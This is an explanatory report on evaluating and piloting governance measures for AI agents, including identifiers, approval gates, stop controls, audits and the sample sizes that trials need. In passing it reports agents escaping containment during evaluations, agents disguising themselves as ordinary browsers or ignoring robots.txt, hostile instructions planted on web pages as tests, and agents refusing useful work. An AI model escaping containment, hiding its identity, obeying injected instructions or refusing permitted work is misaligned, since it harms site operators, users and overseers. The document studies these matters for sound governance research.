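# Evaluating and piloting proposed governance measures for AI agents

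## AI agents and the measures proposed to govern them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on outside systems with little guidance along the way. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket instead of just listing flights as a chatbot would. Most current agents consist of a large language model (the kind of system that powers ChatGPT) and ordinary software around it, called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model instructions, turns the model's text into actions such as opening a web page, running code or charging a card, and returns the results to the model.

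An AI agent can act on its own errors, or on the instructions of someone misusing it, without a person carrying out the actions. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore proposed a range of governance measures, which are technical, organisational or legal arrangements for preventing, limiting or tracing harm from agents. An airline might refuse bookings from agents that carry no identification. A company might require its agent to get a person's consent before spending money. A legislature might make the company liable for the agent's mistaken purchases. There is little evidence on whether most of the proposed measures reduce harm, although they all sound sensible.

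Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a trip to Lisbon for a conference on the 14th, for under $900, with a hotel near the venue. The agent reads the traveller's calendar, searches several airline sites, picks a fare, fills in the passport details, pays with a stored card and emails the confirmation to the traveller's manager. Nobody specified these steps in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent partly by the fact that the language model determines which actions to take, in what order and how many while the agent is running, so two runs of the same task can take different paths. This makes it hard to judge any step on its own. Reading the passport file is harmless, and so is emailing a stranger, but doing the second straight after the first may be a leak.

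Researchers do not agree on which AI systems count as agents. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), the report of a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in May 2024, describes four properties that a system can have to different degrees, and sets no cutoff: complex goals, a complex environment, independent planning, and direct action. The report describes an assistant that books flights as "moderately agentic", with a lot of direct action but only moderate planning. The complexity of its environment depends on whether it uses a fixed set of booking interfaces or browses the open web.

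*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveys 30 widely used products. To give a yes-or-no rule for inclusion, it set thresholds such as the ability to make at least three tool calls unaided and write access to a computer. It also required generality, which would exclude an agent that could only handle travel. Such an agent could still empty someone's bank account, so for governance the ability to act probably matters more than breadth.

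### Who can act on an agent

Six parties can influence what the travel agent does. The model developer trains the language model and can change it, monitor how customers use it or cut off a customer's access. The agent developer builds the booking product on top of the model, chooses its tools and writes its standing instructions. The deployer puts the product into use, and here might be a corporate travel agency that sets spending limits for its clients. The user is the traveller, who gives the agent its task and may have to approve the payment. The operators of the tools and websites that the agent visits, such as the airline, the hotel platform and the bank, did not choose the agent, but they can block it, ask it to identify itself or refund what it bought. A regulator can impose requirements on all the others and fine them, but does not change the software itself.

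One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, sell both models and finished agents. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in their survey run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a change at one of three companies can affect agents that dozens of others sell.

The line between agent developer and deployer causes more practical trouble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what each software kit for building agents leaves for the deployer to add. OpenAI's Agents SDK includes checks on inputs and outputs and tracing of what the agent did, but the deployer has to add enforcement for individual actions. Neither that kit nor Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK supplies a way to narrow permissions when one agent passes work to another. If the travel agent hands the hotel search to a second agent, the deployer can't rely on either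 kit to keep the second agent from using the card.

Some laws already divide duties between developers and deployers. According to *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's guide to the EU's AI Act and Colorado's law on automated decisions, the developer may have to test the system and maintain its documentation and logs, while the deployer decides how to use it, gives notices to end users and follows the developer's instructions. The firm advises companies to specify each party's duties in their contracts. The airline whose site the agent visits is neither its developer nor its deployer, although it may be best placed to notice when something goes wrong.

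### Three places to put a measure

Toner and colleagues sort technical measures into three layers. The model layer is the language model. The system layer includes the model and its scaffolding, including the software that determines which actions the agent can take and records those it takes. The ecosystem layer is everything the agent interacts with, such as payment networks and online platforms.

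A $900 limit on the Lisbon trip could be set at any of the three layers. At the model layer, the developer trains or instructs the model to respect budgets, and it usually will. Toner and colleagues judged in 2024 that such measures seemed able to make bad behaviour rarer but not to rule an action out. At the system layer, the agent developer writes code that blocks any payment above $900. The block works whatever text the model produces, provided the agent has no other way to pay. At the ecosystem layer, the bank issues a card with a $900 limit, which applies even if the agent's own software has a bug. But the bank doesn't know whether the traveller wanted Lisbon or London, so its limit won't stop the agent from buying a ticket to the wrong city for less than $900.

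The workshop's participants noticed early that the companies that build and sell agents are not the main influence on the ecosystem. Setting up an ecosystem measure therefore requires the consent of many outside firms, but once the measure exists, a careless agent developer will find it harder to avoid.

Events in 2026 made the outer two layers more important. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a July evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports that systems Anthropic was evaluating reached third parties after a configuration error in the set-up around the model gave them internet access. The article concludes that an agent's risk depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model.

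Company practice lags behind this. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reviews reports that organisations filed under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme for disclosing how they manage AI risk. Of the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents, eight described risk assessments that cover the agent's tools, data, memory and connected systems as well as its model.

### What the measures are for

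The 2024 workshop also produced an early list of measures: identification for agents, real-time monitoring, activity logs, ways to interrupt an agent, and ways to reverse its actions. Agents performed poorly at the time. When participants asked one to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated* (Glassman, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which shows scores on a leading test of computer use rising from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025. The list of measures has changed far less than the agents have, and most of the workshop's items appear in every later catalogue.

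The fullest of those catalogues is *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide that Jam Kraprayoon, Zoe Williams and Rida Fayyaz wrote for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in April 2025. It sorts measures into five categories by the outcome they serve.

Alignment measures make the agent behave as the person it acts for would want, for example by matching its attitude to risk to the user's so that it doesn't book a 35-minute connection for a nervous traveller. Control measures set outside limits on what the agent can do or make lasting. The guide's examples include rollback, which means reversing an agent's actions after the fact. Visibility measures let people see what agents are doing and whose they are. One example is an agent identifier, a label or credential that tells others that an actor is an AI agent and who is responsible for it. Security and robustness measures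 defend against outsiders. They include tests in which someone plants hostile instructions on a hotel's web page to find out whether the agent obeys them. Societal integration covers laws and institutions, such as a liability regime that settles who pays when an agent buys a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city.

These categories are not meant to be strictly separate. A visibility measure can support a legal one, since a liability regime is easier to run when logs show what happened. Measures can also conflict. A complete log of the travel agent's work would help an investigator, but it would be bad for privacy because it would contain passport numbers and a record of someone's movements.

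The IAPS field guide calls its own examples "largely untested" and says that the development of such measures is still in its infancy. That still seems to be true a year and a half later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) says that governing even a single agent is "not an easy or solved problem" and that there is often no consensus on how to address failures or gauge how frequent they are. It still lists the field guide as reputable guidance for organisations, but that does not mean the measures have been tested.

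### From proposal to deployment

Much confusion about agent governance comes from failing to distinguish between measures that exist on paper, measures in use and measures that work. Five stages help to separate them, and an identifier for the travel agent can illustrate each stage.

The identifier is proposed when a paper describes what it would contain and who would issue it. It is prototyped once somebody writes code that attaches it to a booking request. It is bench-tested once researchers have tried it in an artificial setting, such as a mock airline site with a thousand simulated bookings, some from impostors. It is piloted when one airline accepts it on real bookings for three months, with a plan for finding out what changes. It is deployed when the airline uses it with no end date, and perhaps no plan to study its effects.

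*When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) tested the effect of placing a comprehensive written governance procedure before an agent's task. The procedure helped only when the model had reasoning capacity to spare. The form of the text also mattered. On cases of prior authorisation, in which a US health insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment, the most capable models succeeded on 40% of single attempts with the uniform procedure, and on 68% when the researchers replaced it with a task-specific statement of what a finished decision must satisfy. The researchers wrote that statement from the case's policy and published standards, without using the answer key. Adding more governance text can therefore be a waste. But this bench test measured correct answers on prepared cases, and only use in real conditions could show whether patients at a real insurer would come to less harm.

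A measure does not have to go through the stages in order. A developer can add a pop-up reading "Confirm purchase?" to the travel agent in an afternoon and ship it to a million people without anyone checking whether they read it. Larger measures have also been adopted before there was much evidence that they work. Many AI companies have adopted voluntary safety frameworks, which commit them to specified safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. TechInformed, reporting on the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of the field, notes that twice as many companies had published such frameworks as a year earlier, while "real-world evidence of their effectiveness remains limited".

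Outsiders often can't tell whether an agent product's safeguards have been tested. Only four of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed have public safety evaluations specific to the agent. The developers of the others may have run tests without publishing the results.

Governments have also recommended measures before there is evidence that they work. On 22 January 2026, Singapore issued guidance for companies that deploy agents, with technical and non-technical measures to reduce risk (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Conventus Law reports that Singapore also invited feedback on the framework and case studies that demonstrate good practice. Such case studies will show that a measure is feasible, but they are weak evidence that it prevents harm, because firms choose which cases to submit and seldom submit failures.

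There may have been good reasons not to wait. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) found in July that no other dedicated framework for agents existed, from the European Union, the United States or anyone else, although this somewhat overstates the gap because Australia's signals intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners also issued guidance on adopting agents in 2026. Companies were deploying agents anyway, and an untested recommendation may well be better than none. But a government that moves early loses the chance to compare firms that follow the advice with firms that have never heard it.

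### Which measures someone could test

A measure is worth close study if somebody has proposed it in concrete terms, an identifiable party would put it in place, and its supporters make a claim that could turn out false. Many ideas in the catalogues fail at least one of these criteria. For example, the field guide's scheme for giving everyone fair access to agents has no obvious implementer yet. The measures in the table meet all three criteria, and they line up well with the questions that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says governance has to settle: who is liable, how to monitor and audit, which actions to permit, and how agents should identify and authenticate themselves.

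| Measure | Who would put it in place | A claim that could turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers and disclosure | Agent developers, website operators | The airline can trace a bad booking to a responsible party |
| Activity logs and incident reports | Agent developers, deployers | Investigators can work out what the agent did and fix the cause |
| Approval gates (the agent waits for a person's consent) | Agent developers, deployers | People catch wrong purchases and do not just click yes |
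| Stop controls and rollback | Deployers, banks, airlines | Less of the loss remains after an error |
| Written rules and permission limits | Agent developers, deployers | The agent oversteps less often and still finishes its work |
| Liability, insurance and outside audits | Legislatures, courts, insurers, auditors | Firms take more care, and auditors find faults that the firms missed |

A measure may pass such a test under favourable conditions but work less well in ordinary use, for example if half the airlines ignore the identifier and tired travellers approve everything.

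In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms try a product under supervision and sometimes relaxes certain rules for them. Sandboxes also have an obvious implementer and many concrete proposals, but they serve a different purpose from the measures in the table. A sandbox is one of the few settings in which a regulator could watch a real airline, bank and agent try out an identifier or a spending limit before it becomes a legal requirement, though it does little by itself to stop an agent from buying the wrong ticket.

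## How far deployed agents follow the proposals

The 2025 AI Agent Index, the survey by Staufer and colleagues, is the main source on how many of these measures have reached products. It records 45 items about each of 30 products as of 31 December 2025. The items include when an agent asks for approval, how a user can stop it and who has tested it.

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates. They kept general-purpose products that anyone can use without programming and that either attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent company. Of these, 12 are chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, which click and type on web pages, and 13 are enterprise platforms on which companies set up agents for sales, support and similar work. The survey leaves out agents that companies keep for internal use.

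Seven of the researchers filled in the entries from product documentation, websites, demos, papers and legal terms, and a second person checked each entry. The researchers opened accounts where they could and looked at the interfaces, but they ran no experiments on how the agents behave. They gave each company four weeks to correct its draft entries. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 products received substantive comments. The Index therefore mostly records what companies have chosen to publish.

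### The counts, measure by measure

In the table, an identification string is the line of text a browser or bot uses to identify itself to a website. IP ranges are the blocks of internet addresses its traffic comes from. Sandboxing means running an agent in a closed-off environment to contain its mistakes.

| Measure | What public documents showed for the 30 products |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 had no documented default behaviour; 3 supported watermarks on generated media |
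| Identification to websites | 7 published stable identification strings and IP ranges; 1 signed its requests cryptographically; 6 used strings and addresses that resemble a person browsing in Chrome |
| Records that the user can see | 10 gave detailed traces of actions and reasoning; 6 gave only summarised reasoning |
| Approval gates | 3 asked before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands; 4 asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments |
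| Stop controls | 20 documented a way to pause or stop; 4 ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them |
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 9 documented sandboxing; 8 limited the permissions of the agent's tools; 9 documented no guardrails at all |
| Outside checks | 3 documented third-party testing; 18 ran a bug bounty or another scheme for reporting vulnerabilities |

Stop controls are the most widely documented of the proposed measures, and cryptographic signing is the rarest. This may be because a stop button helps the paying customer, while a signature mainly helps the websites that the agent visits. Documented stop controls can still be crude, and on some enterprise platforms the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

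Staufer and colleagues write that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, but they base this on 21 products that have no *documented* default, and some of those may well disclose it. The count of three for third-party testing (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) is probably too low, because the Index's own entries for Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent also list outside tests. Few products have approval gates, but some chat products without them still stop after one set of actions and wait for the user's next message.

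The Index's most quoted result concerns safety information, which it covers in eight fields per product: guardrails, sandboxing, risks evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. The share of entries without public information was 66% for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi each had information in one.

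An empty "known incidents" field may mean that nothing had gone wrong. Only eight products had known incidents or reported security concerns, so this field could account for as many as 22 of the 135 blanks. Even without this field, more than half of the entries would be blank.

None of the 45 fields covers rollback or insurance, so the Index provides no count for either.

### Three products compared

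ChatGPT Agent comes closest to the proposals. It works on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, not on the user's machine. It needs the user's input before checking out a shopping cart, requires the user to watch during some sensitive tasks, and can be stopped at any time. It is also the only product that signs its web requests, which lets a website verify where they came from. But the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page notes that its requests can also carry a generic browser string like Chrome's, so a website that doesn't check signatures may mistake the agent for a person. The outside testing on that page, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covered biological risks, so it doesn't show whether the agent makes everyday mistakes such as buying the wrong plane ticket.

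Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, operates with much less supervision. The researchers never saw it ask for approval. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* page lists no sandboxing, third-party testing or internal safety results. Comet shows its user a full trace of its actions, but outsiders see far less. Its requests appear to come from the user's home internet address, and third parties report that it uses the same identification string as Chrome. Amazon has sued Perplexity over this. Its complaint, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, alleges that Perplexity "purposely configured" Comet not to identify its agent's activity in Amazon's store.

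HubSpot, which makes customer relationship software, sells Breeze as a set of templates from which a business builds its own agents. When the business sets up an action, approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a database record changes, can run in the background without approval. Breeze agents mostly work on the business's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do to outsiders. HubSpot's safety disclosure is largely about compliance. It has certificates for data security and privacy, and its *Breeze Agents* page lists general AI risk frameworks. The firm PacketLabs tested Breeze for security holes, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

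The same measure can therefore have different effects in different products. When ChatGPT Agent asks for approval of a purchase, the user requested it minutes ago and is probably still at the screen. When a Breeze agent starts at 3 a.m., nobody is available to approve its actions. A law that required approval before every consequential action would barely change ChatGPT Agent, but it would stop Breeze agents from doing much of what businesses buy them for.

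### Comparison with the first Index

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, with 33 fields of information on each. It found a published safety policy for 13 systems (19%), internal safety evaluations for five (7%) and external safety evaluations for six (9%). Of 30 products in the second edition, 15 (50%) have a reference to a safety framework, five (17%) have disclosed internal safety results and three (10%) have documented third-party testing.

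The large one-year increase in safety policies between the two editions of the AI Agent Index could be due entirely to how systems were selected. Eighteen of the 67 systems in the first edition came from academic groups, which have little reason to write a corporate safety policy, while the second edition favours large companies, which often have one. The questions also changed, and only nine fields carried over unaltered, according to the Index's *Further Details* page. Measuring a trend would require rescoring the developers that appear in both editions by one set of rules.

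The counts have also changed while the products stayed the same. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 fields with no public information and five agents with known incidents. The current paper reports 227 and eight. The team accepts corrections on a rolling basis, so differences of this size between versions are not evidence that developers became more secretive or agents more accident-prone.

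In June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, so any of its counts could now be wrong about current products. For example, the page for ChatGPT Agent lists GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 among the available models, so it describes the product of late 2025. The counts for approval gates, stop controls and identification strings are probably the least reliable, because a developer can change these features in a routine software update.

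### Three kinds of gap

A product that seems to lack a measure may really lack it, or may have it without documenting it, as when an agent always stops before paying but no public page mentions this. Or the developer may document a measure that doesn't work as described, such as a stop button that closes the window but doesn't stop the booking.

The Index marks a measure "None" when someone has confirmed that it is absent and "None found" when the researchers found no public information about it. Most of the counts that critics quote rest on "None found", which does not distinguish an absent measure from an undocumented one. For example, Staufer and colleagues list HubSpot's Breeze among the products with no documented way to stop a running agent. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* goes further and asserts that no mechanism exists for stopping a single running agent. But Adversa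 AI is a security vendor, and HubSpot's customers could check this more reliably by trying to stop one.

The Index cannot systematically detect measures that don't work as described, because nobody tested them. It still includes a few such cases, because outsiders complained. Perplexity publishes identification strings for its bots, but Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic signatures to get past blocks. Anthropic states that its bots respect robots.txt, the file that lists where bots should not go on a website, but the Claude Code entry also cites site operators' accounts of bots that at times seemed to ignore their preferences. Cases like these come to light when site operators have the skill to notice and a reason to speak up, so they can't show how common the problem is.

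The Index's own descriptions of Comet conflict on whether users can intervene while it runs. The paper lists Comet as one of two browser agents with "no means for user involvement during execution", but according to the website, the user can pause or stop it at any time. Perhaps the researchers meant that a user can halt Comet but not redirect it. Testing the product for a few minutes would settle this.

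### An audit that would find the other gaps

A behavioural audit would run the products and compare what they do with what their developers have published. Much of the preparation is already done, since Staufer and colleagues have released their full annotations and archived the web pages behind them. Auditors could turn each documented measure into a testable claim. Where the documents don't mention a measure, auditors would run the same test to find out whether the product has it.

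The auditors would buy ordinary accounts, so that developers couldn't give them special treatment, and keep the default settings. For enterprise platforms, they would build a typical agent from the standard templates. The agents would work on the auditors' own realistic airline, hotel and shop websites, so that the server would record every request an agent makes, whatever the agent's screen shows.

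| Claim under test | What the auditors do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent discloses that it is an AI | Have it arrange a booking by chat with a member of the audit team, who eventually asks whether it is human | How often it discloses unprompted, and how often when asked |
| It identifies itself to websites | Send it to the test websites | The string, address and any signature on each request |
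| It asks before paying | Give it tasks that end in a purchase with a test card, sometimes behind a button that reads only "Continue" | Purchases that reach the server before the user consents |
| It stops on command | Press stop at a randomly chosen step | Requests that arrive afterwards, and whether the booking goes through |
| It stays inside its sandbox | Place dummy files with unique marker text outside the permitted area | Any marker text in its output or on the test websites |
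| Its trace is complete | Compare the trace with the server's record | Actions that the trace omits or misdescribes |

A person would also do the same tasks in an ordinary browser, which would give the auditors a baseline for telling agent traffic from human traffic.

One run per test is too few, because an agent can take a different path each time. If an agent asks before paying in all 60 independent runs, the auditors can be 95% confident that it skips the question less than about 5% of the time. Getting that figure below 1% takes roughly 300 runs without a failure. Six tests with 60 runs each on 30 products would take 10,800 runs. The server could score most of them automatically, but a person would have to score the 1,800 that are chat conversations, so a first audit might cover ten products instead.

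Comparing the documentation with the test results would distinguish three kinds of gap. A documented measure that fails in the tests doesn't operate as described. A measure that works in the tests but appears in no document is undocumented. A measure found in neither is probably absent, although it might be triggered only by conditions that the auditors never created. For example, an agent might ask for approval only for purchases above $500, when every test purchase cost less.

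Outsiders have already done some testing of this sort, but to answer different questions. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, a page on a software review site, reports a conversation between HubSpot's support agent and a simulated customer, with scores for relevance, completeness and accuracy. Testers could use similar simulated customers to check whether the agent admits to being an AI.

Casper and colleagues suggested that governance bodies and academic labs coordinate systematic tests of agents. In AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), one of the first Index's two leaders proposed that governance institutions keep their own index. A public body would be well placed to do both, because it could repeat the tests after major product updates and ask developers to explain failures. Combining the two would also weaken developers' incentive to game the index with perfunctory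 disclosures, such as one sentence on a help page, because these wouldn't help an agent pass a test. Casper and colleagues declined to publish scorecards partly because they worried about this kind of gaming.

Auditors who use a product from outside still couldn't tell whether the developer monitors accounts for misuse, keeps its own activity logs or has paid for an outside test that it never published. To check these measures, they would need the developer's records, probably under a confidentiality agreement, and developers that ignored a request to correct a draft entry may not share them.

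## What would show that a governance measure works

A behavioural audit can show that a product has an approval gate that works as documented, but not that travellers lose less money because of it. To find that out, someone has to run the same agent on the same sort of tasks with and without the gate, and compare the harm.

Ordinary evaluations of agents don't compare how an agent performs with and without a safeguard. An evaluation might find that an agent buys the wrong ticket in one booking out of 50. Testers could repeat that measurement every month for years without learning whether any particular safeguard helps.

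*RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that agents with no safeguard made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of cases, which is a result about the agents. The rate was 8.1% when the researchers added a check on the text the agents wrote. That difference is a result about the measure, but it is borderline. With 1,600 cases per condition, the p-value was 0.060, so a useless check would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. A check that ran before each action lowered the rate by a statistically significant amount.

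Much of the current work on measurement is about agents rather than governance measures. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts that the Brookings Institution, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley held in October 2025. Most of the paper's research agenda concerns how to measure what agents do, such as how reliable they are over long tasks. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation* describes a follow-up programme that aims to produce a measurement roadmap, methods for field testing and shared technical sandboxes. This work is useful because detecting a fall in harm requires a way to measure harm. But researchers could complete the whole programme and still not know whether agent identifiers reduce fraud.

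### Efficacy, effectiveness, adoption and fidelity

A measure's efficacy is its effect when people apply it correctly under favourable conditions, while its effectiveness is its effect in ordinary use. Much of the gap between the two comes from adoption (the share of relevant firms or agents that use the measure) and fidelity (how closely those users apply it as designed). For example, an airline that accepts agent identifiers but never checks whether they are genuine has adopted the measure with low fidelity.

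As a rough approximation:

overall fall in harm = efficacy × adoption × fidelity

Suppose that checking identifiers stops 80% of fraudulent bookings when an airline does it properly. If the airlines that adopt the check suffer 25% of all the fraud, and they do it properly on 60% of bookings, fraud falls by 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.60, or 12%. Suppose also that a card limit stops only 30% of the fraud, but banks switch it on by default for 90% of cards and it works 95% of the time. The limit cuts fraud by about 26%, more than twice as much as the identifier check.

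Adoption in this calculation means the share of the harm that adopters account for, which can be much smaller than their share of the market. If the airlines that sign up already had good fraud teams and suffered only 10% of the fraud, total fraud falls by less than 5%. Voluntary schemes probably attract firms like these. The formula also assumes that a measure works equally well at any level of adoption. An identifier may be nearly useless until most websites check it, in which case low adoption reduces the benefit by more than the formula implies.

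Measuring the three quantities separately helps because a shortfall in each needs a different remedy. A legal mandate can raise adoption, but it can't fix a measure that fails even when everyone applies it correctly.

### Side effects to record

A governance measure can reduce harm by preventing an agent from doing useful work, so a trial has to record lost task success alongside harm. In *AgentGuard* (2026), researchers gave a coding agent guardrails learned from its earlier misbehaviour, and three reviewers classified 300 runs. In 55 of them, the agent failed to finish harmless work that it could have done. The reviewers also had a category for runs in which the guardrails introduced bad behaviour that the unguarded agent had not shown, and any trial should include one.

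Governance measures vary a lot in how much they reduce an agent's useful work. *RAIL Guard* found that rewriting an agent's output reduced its usefulness by 22.3%, while checking its tool calls did not measurably reduce task completion. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), safety checks on upgrades to an agent's components cut unsafe activations by 60 percentage points and task success by about 5.5 points. The 5.5-point drop is based on only 15 paired runs (p = 0.094), so the true drop could be close to zero or considerably larger.

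An agent can cause harm by not doing its work. A traveller whose agent refuses to rebook a cancelled flight may spend the night in an airport. The medical study *First, do NOHARM* (2025) handled this well by having expert raters score the harm from omitting appropriate actions as well as from taking inappropriate ones.

Researchers can easily record delay but may forget to. A fare can expire while the agent waits for consent, so the slowest tenth of approvals may matter more than the average. Privacy loss is harder to assess, because a leaked log may do no visible damage until long after the trial ends. Researchers can at least record what personal data the measure collects, who can read it and for how long.

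Harm can also move to agents that the measure doesn't cover. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 false bookings a month, half of them through one platform. The platform introduces an identity check that stops 400 of the 500 false bookings made there. If the fraudsters then make 300 of those bookings through other agents that nobody checks, total fraud falls by only 10%, while the platform truthfully reports a fall of 80%. Only the airlines, which see bookings from every platform, could detect that most of the blocked fraud had moved elsewhere.

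### Bench tests, simulations and attacks

The cheapest way to test a measure is a bench test, in which researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the measure, as many times as their budget allows. Any difference beyond chance is due to the measure, so a good bench test can establish efficacy in the setting the researchers built. It can't show how often the problem occurs outside that setting, or whether anyone would apply the measure properly.

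Even the efficacy result can be unreliable if the test is small. *When Agent Governance Helps* compared weaker models with and without one added sentence telling them to check that their changes had been saved. Success doubled, but only from 2 tasks in 20 to 4 in 20, and the researchers call their findings exploratory.

Some harms, such as collusion, appear only when agents interact, so measures against them have to be tested on several agents together, for example in a simulation. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents run competing firms in a simulated market, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no governance and 5.6% of runs with enforced sanctions.

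Simulated results, however, depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulated world. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four artificial buyers and four artificial sellers the same values, costs and instructions, and changed only the trading rules. The agents realised 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when they submitted sealed bids to a central clearing system, but only 56.4% when he paired them at random to bargain. The effect of the rules also differed between models. Gemini reached 100% under central clearing and 35.2% in a continuous auction, while Claude Sonnet did better in the auction. A governance measure that works in one simulated market may therefore fail in another, so researchers should test it in different markets before they claim a general effect. Few have done so at any scale. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that such economic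 simulations are often limited to two-agent markets with fixed protocols.

In an adversarial test, skilled people or other AI systems try to defeat the measure. One success proves that the measure can fail, but a hundred failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it works, because a better attacker may succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst possible. It cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. Attackers should be allowed to study the measure before the test, since a defence that stops last year's attacks may not stop new ones. The most useful result is probably how much more time or money an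 attack takes with the measure in place, though the test can't show how often real attackers will try.

### Trials in real use

Tabassi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't substitute for tests in deployment-like conditions, such as controlled pilots and monitored trials with real users. Casper and Mindermann suggest that field tests may start small and controlled, then widen gradually, as clinical drug trials do.

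A randomised field trial assigns the measure to users, firms or tasks at random. Careful users are then about equally likely to be in either group, so a difference in harm is good evidence that the measure caused it. The analysis has to compare everyone assigned the measure with everyone not assigned it, including people who found a way to switch it off. Those people are probably less careful than average, so leaving them out would make the measure look better than it is.

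*First, do NOHARM* shows that a randomised study can have harm as its outcome. It covered 101 physicians and 606 responses to medical cases. But it used written cases, and it tested help from an AI system rather than a measure for governing one. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Clinicians reported problems with a live agent, and the researchers sorted these into five themes and tested fixes in controlled experiments before releasing them. These experiments compared versions of the agent, so they can't show what would have happened without the governance arrangements around it.

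Randomisation can mislead when the groups affect each other. If fraudsters blocked by the identity check switch to accounts without it, harm rises in the comparison group and the check appears to work better than it does. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising whole airlines or cities, but then they have far fewer units to compare.

A staggered rollout suits a measure that a company plans to give all its customers. The company randomly assigns customers to get it in January, March or May, and at each date researchers compare those who have the measure with those still waiting. The comparison remains valid after a model update in April if everyone gets the update at once and the measure works about as well on the new model as on the old. Otherwise, the results mix the measure's effects on the two models. Once everyone has the measure, there is no comparison group, so the design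 provides little evidence about long-run effects, such as whether people stop reading approval requests after a year.

When a law or company decision affects some agents and not others, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment, without randomising, and check whether harm fell more among the affected agents than among the rest. Of these designs, only this one can readily capture effects across a whole jurisdiction, including patchy adoption, evasion and displaced harm. But the places that pass such laws may differ from those that don't, and harm may already have been falling there. The law can also change the records. If a state requires firms to report incidents, reported incidents will go up even if the true number goes down.

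### How many tasks a trial needs

Serious harm is rare on any single task, which makes it expensive to study. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 task in 1,000, and a measure would bring this down to 1 in 2,000. Trial designers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, known as the trial's power. They usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive when the measure does nothing, known as the significance level. For two equal groups, or arms, a standard approximation for the number of tasks in each is:

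n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates without and with the measure, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, the formula gives about 47,000 tasks per arm. Researchers would expect about 47 harms in one arm and 23 or 24 in the other, so the result of a 94,000-task trial would depend on roughly 70 harms.

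Even this is too optimistic, because it treats every task as independent. Tasks from the same user tend to be similar: one person may book mostly complicated trips, while another books the same train each time. The intra-user correlation, ρ, measures this similarity, where 0 means none. With m tasks per user, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many tasks as it would if they were independent. For 100 tasks per user and a correlation of 0.02, that factor is 2.98, which raises the requirement to about 140,000 tasks per arm, or 1,400 users.

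| Situation | Tasks needed per arm |
|---|---|
| Harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, all tasks independent | 47,000 |
| The same, but the trial detects only half of the harms | 94,000 |
| The same as the first row, with 100 tasks per user and a correlation of 0.02 | 140,000 |
| Only half the users apply the measure, so harm falls by a quarter instead of a half, all tasks independent | 220,000 |
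| Harm is ten times as common and falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, all tasks independent | 4,700 |

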